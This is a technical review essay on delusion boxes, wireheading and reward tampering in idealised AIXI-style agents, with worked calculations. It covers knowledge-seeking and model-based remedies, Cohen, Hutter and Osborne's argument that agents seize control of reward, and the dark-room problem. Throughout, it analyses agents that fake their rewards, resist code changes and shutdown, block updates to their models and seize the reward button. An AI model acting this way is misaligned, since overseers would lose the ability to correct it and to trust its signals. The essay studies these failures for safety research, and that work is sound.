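The agent treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes actions as input and prints observations. Before observing anything, it gives every program $q$ a prior weight $\rho(q)$. In AIXI, a program of $n$ bits has weight $2^{-n}$, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. As the history $h$ grows, the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match its observations. The total weight of the remaining programs is $\rho(h)$, and their relative weights give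 the probability of each possible next observation.

The agent also has a utility function $u$, which scores a history, and a horizon function $w$, which sets how much the score at each future step counts. It values an action $a$ and a history $h$ as follows:

$$v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao), \qquad v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_a v(ha).$$

For each action, the agent considers every observation $o$ that might follow, then the best action it could take next, and so on into the future. It adds up the utilities along the way, weighted by probability and by the horizon, and takes the action with the highest total. The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

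| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
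| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the agent discards programs | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

### What the box does

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent writes $d_t$ itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

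For the robot, the inner environment is the room, and the box sits between the lens and the rest of the robot. A function that always returns a black frame has the same effect as the curtain, but the box is more flexible because it can also change only one corner of the picture. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nobody in the room can respond to it. Ring and Orseau intend the box as an abstraction of the control that any capable agent will have over its immediate surroundings, including the hardware that delivers its reward.

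### Rewards and goals

The reward-seeking agent has the simplest reason to use the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can have the box replace the reward with 1 and leave everything else unchanged. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument when he predicted that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau also calculate how confident the agent needs to be that a box exists.

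Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $r$ its average reward per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying the box yields at least $P \times 1$, even if the agent gets nothing when there turns out to be no box. Leaving the box alone yields at most $P r + (1-P) \times 1$, since no environment can pay more than 1 per step. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

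$$P > P r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time $P$ passes 2/3. An agent that averages 0.9 has a higher threshold, 0.91, because it has more to lose from a failed attempt. The threshold is below 1 whenever $r$ is below 1.

The calculation is heavily biased against using the box, since it assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that a world without a box gives the full reward. If a world without a box also gives $r$, the agent tries the box once $P$ exceeds $r$, which lowers the first threshold from 0.67 to 0.5 but the second only from 0.91 to 0.9. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, would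 not prevent this, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence before it tries the box. Its goal depends only on observations, so a box that prints the right observations achieves it, and the horizon function halves the goal's value with every step of delay. Suppose the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal is $k$ observations long, and the agent needs $l$ steps to achieve the goal without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-k}$ and working without it is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent prefers the box when $P > 2^{k-l}$. If the robot's goal is to see three frames of a tidy room, and tidying takes ten steps, it will try the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. The threshold is lower mostly because the horizon function discounts delay so steeply.

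### Why the prediction-seeking agent blinds itself

The argument about prediction depends on how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes before it has learnt its environment. The agent always guesses the observation with the most weight behind it. If it guesses wrong, the observation that occurred had no more weight than the one it guessed, and therefore at most half of the total. The agent then discards every program that expected something else, so each error removes at least half the remaining weight. After $n$ errors, at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The agent never discards the true program $q$, so the remaining weight can't fall below $\rho(q)$, and the number of errors can't exceed $-\log_2 \rho(q)$. With AIXI's prior, this bound is the program's length in bits.

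Suppose the true environment, with the room and the box in full detail, has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent could make 1,000 errors in learning all of it. But many other programs also contain a delusion box, attached to different rooms. Suppose their combined prior weight is $2^{-50}$. Then the agent needs only about 50 bits of evidence to establish that it has a box, and it can do so while knowing very little about the room.

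Ring and Orseau argue that once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will immediately program the box to print something predictable, such as zeros. It should then make no errors over the next 10,000 steps, whereas it might make another 950 if it kept watching the room.

The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite the reward and can keep observing the room, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, because it could fail to predict anything that still comes from the room. It therefore stops learning about the room as soon as it can. Ring and Orseau compare the use of the box to human drug use, and find that the comparison fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better than the reward-seeking one, which keeps its ability to take in information.

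The figure of 50 errors is only a rough guide. The agent will also make mistakes about the room while it learns about the box, so it may make many more than 50 before it closes its eyes.

A more important limitation is that the environments in this argument are deterministic. An agent makes at most 1,000 errors in a 1,000-bit environment, after which it would predict the room as well as it predicted zeros. The box would then offer no advantage, and the agent would settle the tie by taking the option that comes first in a fixed ordering. So the box saves the agent a limited number of errors once. As with the curtain, the incentive is permanent only if the room never becomes fully predictable.

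### Why the knowledge-seeking agent looks outside

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimise $\rho(h)$, so it looks for observations that rule out many programs. Once the agent knows about the box, printing zeros rules out no more programs, because every program with a box would print the same zeros. With the invented numbers, the remaining weight stays at about $2^{-50}$ while the agent uses the box, whereas watching the room could bring it down towards $2^{-1000}$. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use.

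In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained the intuition behind this. He said that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He also distinguished knowledge from the ability to predict one's own future. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would then be perfect. He said a knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in doing this.

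The hidden seed is only an apparent counterexample to Orseau's principle, because it works fully only for agents with limited computing power. The principle holds for an agent that knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents don't, and one that measured its knowledge by what it had worked out could still produce the appearance of discovery.

Ring and Orseau's conclusion also goes further than their argument. They analyse a version of the agent that uses the true program to predict the results of its actions, although its utility still depends on what a learner would have ruled out. They say only that they "expect" the learning version to behave similarly, but their discussion then says that the learning agent avoids constant use of the box. The difference matters because a learner first has to discover that it can learn more from the room than from the box. In *Universal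 Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) partly closed this gap by proving that, for certain horizon functions, a learning version explores optimally in the long run.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, it may mistake noise for information and watch television static forever, and he accepted that one could call this self-delusion. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, 2013) describes a later version that does not treat noise as information.

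Using $-\rho(h)$ as the utility would also cause trouble in practice. When the remaining weight is $2^{-50}$, the utility is already within $10^{-15}$ of its maximum of zero. An ideal agent would still learn the other 950 bits for that tiny improvement, but an approximate agent, whose estimates contain errors far larger than $10^{-15}$, would have almost no reason to prefer the room to the box.

### Believing in the box

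Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposes scoring an agent on its model of the world instead of its input. He describes the arguments as "not complete proofs though they are written formally". He also counts it as a strength that they don't depend on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities, so an agent that used a single best-fitting model of its environment would have the same incentive to use the delusion box.

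The largest assumption is that the agent believes in the box. According to a footnote, it has already explored its environment, and its estimate of $P$ is high enough for the argument to hold. But an agent of this type doesn't necessarily explore enough to reach such an estimate. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes browser simulations of such agents. In one, the agent starts out nearly certain that the squares next to it are traps. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever if it falls into one, and only 1 point per step if it waits in its corner. So it waits for the whole simulation and never discovers that there are no traps. An agent that expected similar losses from experimenting with its sensors might never find out that it could control them.

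The 2011 arguments therefore show at most what an agent will do once it believes it can rewrite its observations. A robot in the physical world can easily meet this condition, because seeing its own arm pass in front of its camera gives it the evidence it needs.

Simulations support the claim about rewards, though they don't test it very severely. In one *AIXIjs* environment, stepping on a certain tile sets the agent's reward to about $10^{16}$ from then on, whereas the ordinary source of reward in these worlds gives 100. The gold-tile experiments of Majha and colleagues used an extended version of the same software. Those agents knew the layout from the start, except for the position of the ordinary reward, so the experiments share the assumption that the agent has already explored. The difference in reward is also too large to show whether an agent would switch near a threshold like 0.91.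 All the agents sought reward, so the simulations don't test the claim that a prediction-seeking agent would blind itself.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Up to this point, the agents are immortal and risk nothing by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next, and each observation includes the code that will actually run.

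For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent explores only as far as it thinks is safe. Suppose one of two buttons deletes its code for one step and then restores it. After enough bad experiences, the agent will stop pressing that button for good, so it will never find out if the button later becomes harmless.

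To compare the survival agent with the reward-seeking one, Ring and Orseau simplify the situation. The code can only be the original or a "simpleton", which repeats one fixed action and makes the box report a reward of 0. They also assume that the agent can still see everything that happens in the inner environment, including the reward it would have received without the box. The original code sets the reward to 1 while it runs, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent's utility follows the same rule, and the two agents have the same horizon, so their best strategies are identical. The task that the reward was supposed to encourage then influences the reward-seeking agent's behaviour only where it affects the agent's survival.

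Ring and Orseau suggest that real reward-seeking agents with access to a box could behave like this "under reasonable circumstances", which would matter to anyone who wanted to switch one off. But the equivalence depends on what the simpleton does, because a reward-seeking agent protects its code only when its supply of 1s depends on that code. If the simpleton's fixed action made the box report 1 instead of 0, the agent would lose no reward by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a more extreme case, in which a utility-maximising agent agrees to turn itself into a program incapable of further choices in exchange for a larger reward than it could get in any other way.

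Everitt (2016) concludes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Ring and Orseau's agents do both, since they predict what the replacement code would do and score the result by the original utility function. This stops them from casually exchanging their goals for easier ones, but it doesn't help when the original goal already favours the box.

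The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because using the box usually replaces its view of the inner environment, and it may need that view to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect it either to achieve its goal without the box or to find a safe state first and use the box there. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume that the simpleton lets the inner environment's output through unchanged. If the agent loses its code, it faces a complicated world and makes prediction errors for a long time, so it too has a strong reason to survive. But it can't watch for danger without making errors, whereas the reward-seeking agent can watch without losing reward.

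Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent plans 10,000 steps ahead. If it looks at the room once every 100 steps and guesses wrong half the time, it makes 50 errors. If something overwrites its code, this happens on average halfway through, and the agent then guesses wrong on half of the remaining 5,000 steps, making 2,500 errors. Even if looking out prevented every overwrite, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of being overwritten was above 2%. If the agent could instead make itself permanently safe by accepting 40 errors, it would do that first and then never look out again. Ring and Orseau don't calculate this trade-off, but they call it a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent will probably find the box appealing.

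The knowledge-seeking agent also has to prevent changes to its code, because a simpleton wouldn't choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but they argue that it doesn't become a survival agent, because even with its code intact it has to find something it doesn't know. Their argument for this is less direct than the others, because it concerns a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 for every wrong prediction.

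Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. This is a fairly weak recommendation, since the design gives the agent no task and does not limit how it obtains information. Hibbard objected that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, while designers need a way to keep agents with many different goals from deluding themselves.

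## Seeking information, or scoring the world instead of the input (2011–2022)

After 2011, researchers tried two ways to remove an agent's reason to use the delusion box. Orseau kept working on agents that seek knowledge and found a better measure of what they should seek. Hibbard, and later Everitt and Hutter, kept ordinary goals but calculated the score from the agent's model of the world instead of its input.

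### Surprise and information

Orseau described his first knowledge-seeking agent as halfway between AIXI and pure prediction. Like AIXI, it plans its actions using a weighted set of hypotheses, but it needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Its forecast for an observation $e$ is the average of what its hypotheses say:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e).$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the weight the agent gives to hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that this hypothesis gives to the observation. *AIXIjs* implements two versions of the agent. The "Square" agent has utility $-\xi(e)$, and the "Shannon" agent has utility $-\log \xi(e)$, the log loss. Both prefer observations they thought unlikely.

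In a deterministic world, seeking surprising observations is a good way to find knowledge. Each hypothesis gives an observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an observation with $\xi(e) = 1/8$ must contradict hypotheses that hold 7/8 of the weight. Seeing it gives the agent 3 bits of surprise and eliminates those hypotheses. In a random world, $\xi(e)$ can also be small because every hypothesis gives the observation a low probability. The 2011 agent can therefore watch television static forever, because each frame surprises it without eliminating any hypotheses.

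In 2013, Orseau, together with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, replaced surprise with information gain. The utility of an observation is now the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs,

$$\text{Ent}(w) - \text{Ent}(w \mid e), \qquad \text{where } \text{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu.$$

Two coins show the difference. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Before the first toss, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, so either result surprises it by 1 bit. The fair coin teaches it nothing. If the second coin lands heads, the agent's belief that it favours heads rises from 50% to 90%. The entropy of its beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.47, which is a gain of 0.53 bits. The expected values, in bits per toss, develop as follows:

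| | Fair coin: surprise | Fair coin: information | Biased coin: surprise | Biased coin: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Second toss | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| After many tosses | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | about 0 |

The Shannon agent has no preference on the first toss, but after that it prefers the fair coin, which it can't learn from. The information-seeking agent tosses the biased coin until it knows which way the bias goes, and then has nothing more to learn from either coin.

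The expected gain also equals $\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$, where KL is the relative entropy between one hypothesis's forecast and the average forecast. The gain is large when the hypotheses' forecasts differ greatly, and zero when they all give the same forecast, even if that forecast is uncertain.

A single observation can have negative utility under this definition. If the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back at 50% and loses the 0.53 bits it gained from the first toss. The distance between old and new beliefs, which the first section used, would give the second toss 0.74 bits, because the two measures agree only on average. Since losses cancel earlier gains, an agent with finitely many hypotheses can never gain more in total than the entropy it started with, which is 1 bit for the biased coin.

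Orseau and his colleagues proved that the new agent doesn't count noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every computable random environment. It also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, and it avoids traps it couldn't escape. Orseau told Muehlhauser, while the paper was being finished, that the agent would probably be less of a "monomaniac" than its predecessor, leaving one source of information for a while to explore others. He also suspected that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake.

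### The agents in a maze

John Aslanides tested all three agents in small simulated mazes. The standard maze was a 10 × 10 grid with a single reward dispenser, which gave an agent 100 points on 75% of the steps it spent there. At each step, an agent observed which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls and how much reward it had received. It planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each result was an average over 50 runs.

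One experiment put a noise tile next to the starting position. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring to watch it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. *AIXIjs* plots this result but gives no numbers.

It does give figures for mazes without the special tile, where the dispenser itself was the only source of noise. They show the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited by the end, with the standard deviation across runs:

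| Agent | Knows the maze, but not where the dispenser is | Doesn't know the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

An agent that knows the maze has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stay there, because the dispenser's output is the only thing they can't predict. The information-seeking agent expects to learn nothing from any action, so it moves at random. At least part of its lead in the first column comes from this random movement rather than from seeking information in the remaining tiles. In the second column, the agent can learn something from every tile, so its lead reflects its goal much better.

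These percentages also depend on the planner. The Square and Shannon agents both seek surprise, yet they differ by 14 points in the second column. *AIXIjs* attributes this to the Shannon agent's utility, which has no upper limit and so draws the planner towards extremely improbable events. Aslanides also couldn't explain why, in a maze where the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, the two surprise-seeking agents collected more reward than an agent trying to maximise it. He considered a programming error unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The experiments support the predicted difference between seeking surprise and seeking information, but its size may change with other planners.

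*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows a longer run by the information-seeking agent. The agent came across the dispenser early and ignored it. After 440 steps it had discovered more than 90% of the maze but was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because its model kept a separate estimate of the dispenser probability for each tile, and each visit made one estimate slightly more precise. How much information an agent gets from a familiar place therefore depends on how it divides the world into hypotheses.

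### Reading stored random digits

This dependence affects whether an information-seeking agent could still supply its own reward. Suppose the robot finds a disk holding a million random binary digits. The rest of this argument is an inference from the definition of information gain, not a published result.

If the robot's only hypothesis about the disk is that each reading is like a fair coin toss, it gains no information from any digit. But if it has a separate hypothesis for each possible content of the disk, every digit eliminates half of those remaining, and the whole disk gives it a million bits. If the robot gives probability $s$ to the contents being fixed and $1-s$ to the readings being fresh coin tosses, it expects $s$ bits from each new digit. It can test which is true by reading the same 20 digits twice, since coin tosses would repeat with a probability of only about one in a million.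 If the readings match, it then expects almost a full bit from every digit it hasn't read.

When the digits on the disk it found run out, the robot could build a machine that tosses coins and records the results on a new disk, then read it. The hypothesis that the machine is random predicts everything the robot will see, including that the digits stay the same when it reads them again. A robot with only this hypothesis would gain nothing from the new disk.

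The 2011 agents have only deterministic hypotheses, so they would treat every possible sequence of tosses as a different world and gain one bit of information from each digit. A robot might also consider both this description and one in which the tosses are random. If it gives all the possible sequences equal weight, the two descriptions predict the readings equally well, and no number of readings will change how likely it thinks each one is. Its prior weights therefore permanently determine how attractive it finds the machine.

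Orseau's argument that an agent already knows whatever it would put into its environment doesn't rule out this machine, because the robot that built it doesn't know what it will write. Strictly speaking, the information comes from the coins, and the robot has only arranged for a steady supply of it. Unlike the hidden seed, the machine would work even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Designers could choose hypotheses that treat the contents of disks as chance, but the robot would then gain nothing from learning where the furniture is or which books are on a shelf, because no general law predicts those facts either. If such facts do count, few sources provide more information than random digits. A frame showing 10,000 black or white squares at random can provide 10,000 bits, while a frame of a falling cup mostly confirms what the robot already knows. A robot that maximises bits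 would then prefer reading the disk to studying physics. A narrow set of hypotheses reduces this problem but also limits what the agent can learn. In the maze with a known layout, an agent can gain at most 6.6 bits because the dispenser has at most 100 possible locations.

### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard's model-based utility functions keep the agent's goal but apply it to the state of the world instead of the agent's observations. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and uses the model to infer the state of the world. Its utility function scores this inferred state, so observations affect the score only by changing what the agent believes.

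Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference in two lines. If $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$\sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s).$$

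The reward signal $r$ doesn't appear in the second expression. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and expects to win 60% of its games. It can also rewire its sensor to report a win, but will lose on time while doing so. A reward-seeking program values honest play at 0.2 and rewiring at 1. A program that scores the state of the board values honest play at 0.2 and rewiring at −1, because it predicts a loss. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions and which only the reward-seeking agent would enter.

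In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) uses the same principle to explain why he doesn't take methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that outcome by his current values. He concedes that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

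The method also requires someone to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal states. If the agent is a neural network, its designers may not know which internal state corresponds to a won game, let alone to a happy person. To keep the convenience of rewards, Everitt and Hutter treated each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function that the agent should learn and then maximise. They found that this alone does not change the agent's choices, because after the agent updates on a reward $r$, its average estimate of the state's utility is exactly $r$. It therefore values every action, including rewiring the sensor, just as a reward-seeking agent would.

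Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent has two ways of predicting a reward. $B(r \mid s)$ is its forecast of what the sensor will report, and $C(r \mid s)$ is what its beliefs about the utility function imply. In the chess example, the program is certain that a rewired sensor will report 1. But if it doesn't yet know whether the position on the board is a win, a draw or a loss, $C$ gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the two forecasts are the same in every state the action might lead to. They prove that, for these actions, the value reduces to

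$$\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

where the reward has disappeared again. Looking in the fridge passes the test, because the decision to look doesn't by itself make milk more likely. Looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes does not.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and that at least one allowed action exists. The agent will learn the right utility function only if the sensor is accurate when the agent does not interfere with it. Everitt and Hutter leave open how designers could reliably make $C$ agree with $B$.

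### Tampering with beliefs

Everitt and colleagues later analysed such designs with cause-and-effect diagrams, in which each arrow shows that one thing can influence another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. For an ordinary agent, one such path runs through the sensor and the observation.

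One proposed solution keeps the observations but bases the reward on the agent's whole history. If a fixed policy reliably does the task, designers can reward the agent only as long as it follows that policy. This works in principle, but anyone who could write such a reward could usually program the policy directly.

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal as a reward based on the agent's beliefs. It removes the direct arrow from observation to reward, but creates a new path through the predictive model that produces the beliefs. Suppose the agent stores its belief as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means it is 90% sure the room is tidy. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a reward program that still reads the first number will reward an untidy room. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its model from being updated.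 Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will always use its current model, provided the reward program is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Two further conditions are harder to meet. The reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may look for beliefs that the program misinterprets. The observations also have to reveal the state of the task at least some of the time, because training a model to predict observations does not push it to track anything that never affects them. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the agent can stick fake diamonds to its field of view, but it can also clear them off, so remembering where the real diamonds are improves the model's predictions.

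### From reward to prediction

The analysis by Everitt and colleagues explicitly leaves intrinsic objectives such as curiosity to future work, and it doesn't carry over easily to predictive objectives. A tidying robot uses its camera as evidence about the room, so designers can take the camera image out of its score and still score tidiness. A prediction-seeking robot is scored on how well its forecast matches the image, so taking the image out would leave nothing to compare the forecast with.

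Designers could ask the robot to predict the state of the room instead of the next frame. Suppose its task is to predict whether somebody will be in the room at the next step, which it can do with 90% confidence as long as it watches. These are its expected losses in bits per step, calculated from its own beliefs with invented numbers:

| What the robot does | Predicting the frame | Predicting the room |
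|---|---|---|
| Watches the room | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Draws the curtain | 0 | 1 |
| Locks the door of the empty room | 0 | 0 |

The curtain no longer helps, because the robot knows that people still come and go behind it, and after a while it can only guess whether anyone is there. But locking the door works as well as before, because it makes the room itself predictable. So model-based scoring blocks tampering with the sensor but not with the surroundings.

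Hibbard's method is also somewhat circular, because it presupposes an accurate model, and designers chose the predictive objective to get one. If the robot is scored against its own model's estimate of the room's state, a model that makes a simple mistake with high confidence could earn a perfect score. Real frames would normally correct the mistake, but only if the robot has a reason to keep looking.

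Information gain fits this approach better because it already depends on the agent's beliefs instead of directly on its observations. But an agent that could overwrite its belief weights and become certain of an arbitrary hypothesis would reduce its entropy to zero and collect all the reward at once. The agents in the mazes couldn't do this, because their software always updated the weights by Bayes' rule. For an agent that can modify itself, the natural counterpart of the solution by Everitt and colleagues would be to judge every future change of belief by the current model, by which the overwriting would count as a mistake. Nobody in this line of work has proved that this is enough.

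### The message and what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) questions whether an agent can learn from its observations to care about the world at all. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote it, also worked on most of the proposals above. The paper considers an idealised agent whose observations tell it what its goal is, and argues that such an agent can never separate a message from what the message stands for. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward.

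Suppose a person presses a button that sends a robot a reward whenever the robot has tidied the room. The robot might hypothesise that its goal is a tidy room, or that its goal is the signal from the button. As long as the person presses the button correctly, both hypotheses fit every observation, so the robot's relative confidence in them never changes. The robot could experiment by pressing the button itself while the room is untidy. The reward would arrive, as the signal hypothesis predicts, so the experiment gives no evidence against that hypothesis. The experiment refutes the tidy-room hypothesis if that hypothesis says only tidiness produces a reward, but shows nothing if it allows for false signals.

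The argument holds only if the agent learns its goal from observations, initially gives some weight to the possibility that the goal is the signal, can reach the button, and expects to gain by seizing it. Suppose tidying earns 0.9 per step under either hypothesis, while seizing the button earns 1 if the goal is the signal and 0 if it is a tidy room. The robot should then seize the button only if it is more than 90% sure that the goal is the signal. Designers could try to give it a strong prior belief that the goal is a tidy room, and the argument does not show that this is impossible. However, the belief would also have to remain strong enough after the experiment with the button, which takes the robot only a step or two.

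Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem, and have concerns about all of them. In the example of the button, each one weakens a different part of the argument:

- A myopic agent counts only rewards in the near future, so it has no reason to spend a hundred steps on getting to the button. It would still press a button within reach, and it couldn't carry out long projects.
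- An agent that learns by imitation copies what people do and has no reward to seize, but it has no incentive to do better than the people it copies.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring share of the actions a person might take. If a person would seize the button once in a million times, and the agent picks from the top 1%, it will do so at most once in 10,000 times.
- A risk-averse agent judges an action by how badly it might turn out. Seizing the button might earn nothing, so the agent tidies the room, provided it still thinks the goal could be a tidy room.
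- Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from people's behaviour instead of from a reward. Everitt and Hutter had already pointed out that such an agent may alter its own input so that the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter's restriction on actions suggests another reply, although this too is an inference. An agent that is 99% sure the goal is the signal would be certain that seizing the button would bring a reward of 1, but its beliefs about the goal would give that reward a probability of only 0.99. The forecasts differ, so the action isn't allowed. Only an agent with no doubt that the goal is the signal would be allowed to seize the button. But a real agent's estimates never match exactly, so its designers would have to permit small differences, and a tolerance of 2% would let this agent seize it.

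The argument doesn't apply directly to an information-seeking agent, because its goal is fixed from the start and it learns only about the world. It doesn't apply to a prediction-seeking agent either, but for the less reassuring reason that the agent's goal already refers only to the message, leaving no ambiguity to resolve.

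## Agents drawn to dark rooms or to noise (2012–2021)

A prediction-seeking robot with no delusion box or curtain can still go into a dark cupboard, shut the door and predict every frame correctly from then on. The dark-room problem is the objection that any agent that minimises surprise should do something like this. Critics raised it against a theory of the brain, and a long dispute followed about what could make such an agent leave the room. An agent rewarded for surprise has the opposite weakness, called the noisy-TV problem, and stays with a source of pure noise. Between 2018 and 2021, experimenters built agents of both kinds and observed a version of each failure.

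### Surprise and free energy

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free-energy principle, according to which living things act to avoid surprise. Here, the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, the log loss of the organism's model of the world. Friston reasons that an organism that keeps encountering conditions its model makes improbable won't survive long.

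An organism can't usually calculate $p(o)$, because it would have to consider every hidden cause of what it observes. According to Friston, it minimises a quantity called free energy instead, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* writes as

$$F = \text{KL}\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o).$$

Here $q(s)$ is the organism's current belief about the hidden state $s$ of the world, and $p(s \mid o)$ is the belief Bayes' rule would give it after the observation. The relative entropy between them is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. $F$ also equals $\text{KL}(q(s) \,\|\, p(s))$ minus the average of $\log p(o \mid s)$ under $q$. Both terms depend only on the organism's model and its current belief, so it can calculate $F$ without knowing $p(o)$.

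Suppose that in the robot's model, the lamp in its room is on 80% of the time. When the lamp is off, every frame is dark. When it is on, one frame in 16 is dark because something blocks the lens. A dark frame then has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25, and its surprise is 2 bits. After a dark frame, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the lamp is off at 0.8. If the robot still puts it at 0.2, the divergence is 1.2 bits and its free energy is 3.2 bits. Updating its belief can lower this only to 2 bits. To go lower, the robot has to act, for example by switching on the lamp, because a lit frame has a surprise of only 0.42 bits.

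### The dark room

This robot leaves the dark only because its model predicts light. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a LessWrong post, quotes Friston on how friends and colleagues react to his principle. He says they invariably answer that it means they should close their eyes or look for a dark room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton presents it as a dilemma. If an agent only counts how often each observation occurs, without interpreting its data, its best strategy is to block its senses or go to the least stimulating place it can find. If the agent can interpret its data in any way, the problem disappears, but then almost any behaviour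 reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the free-energy principle is true by definition.

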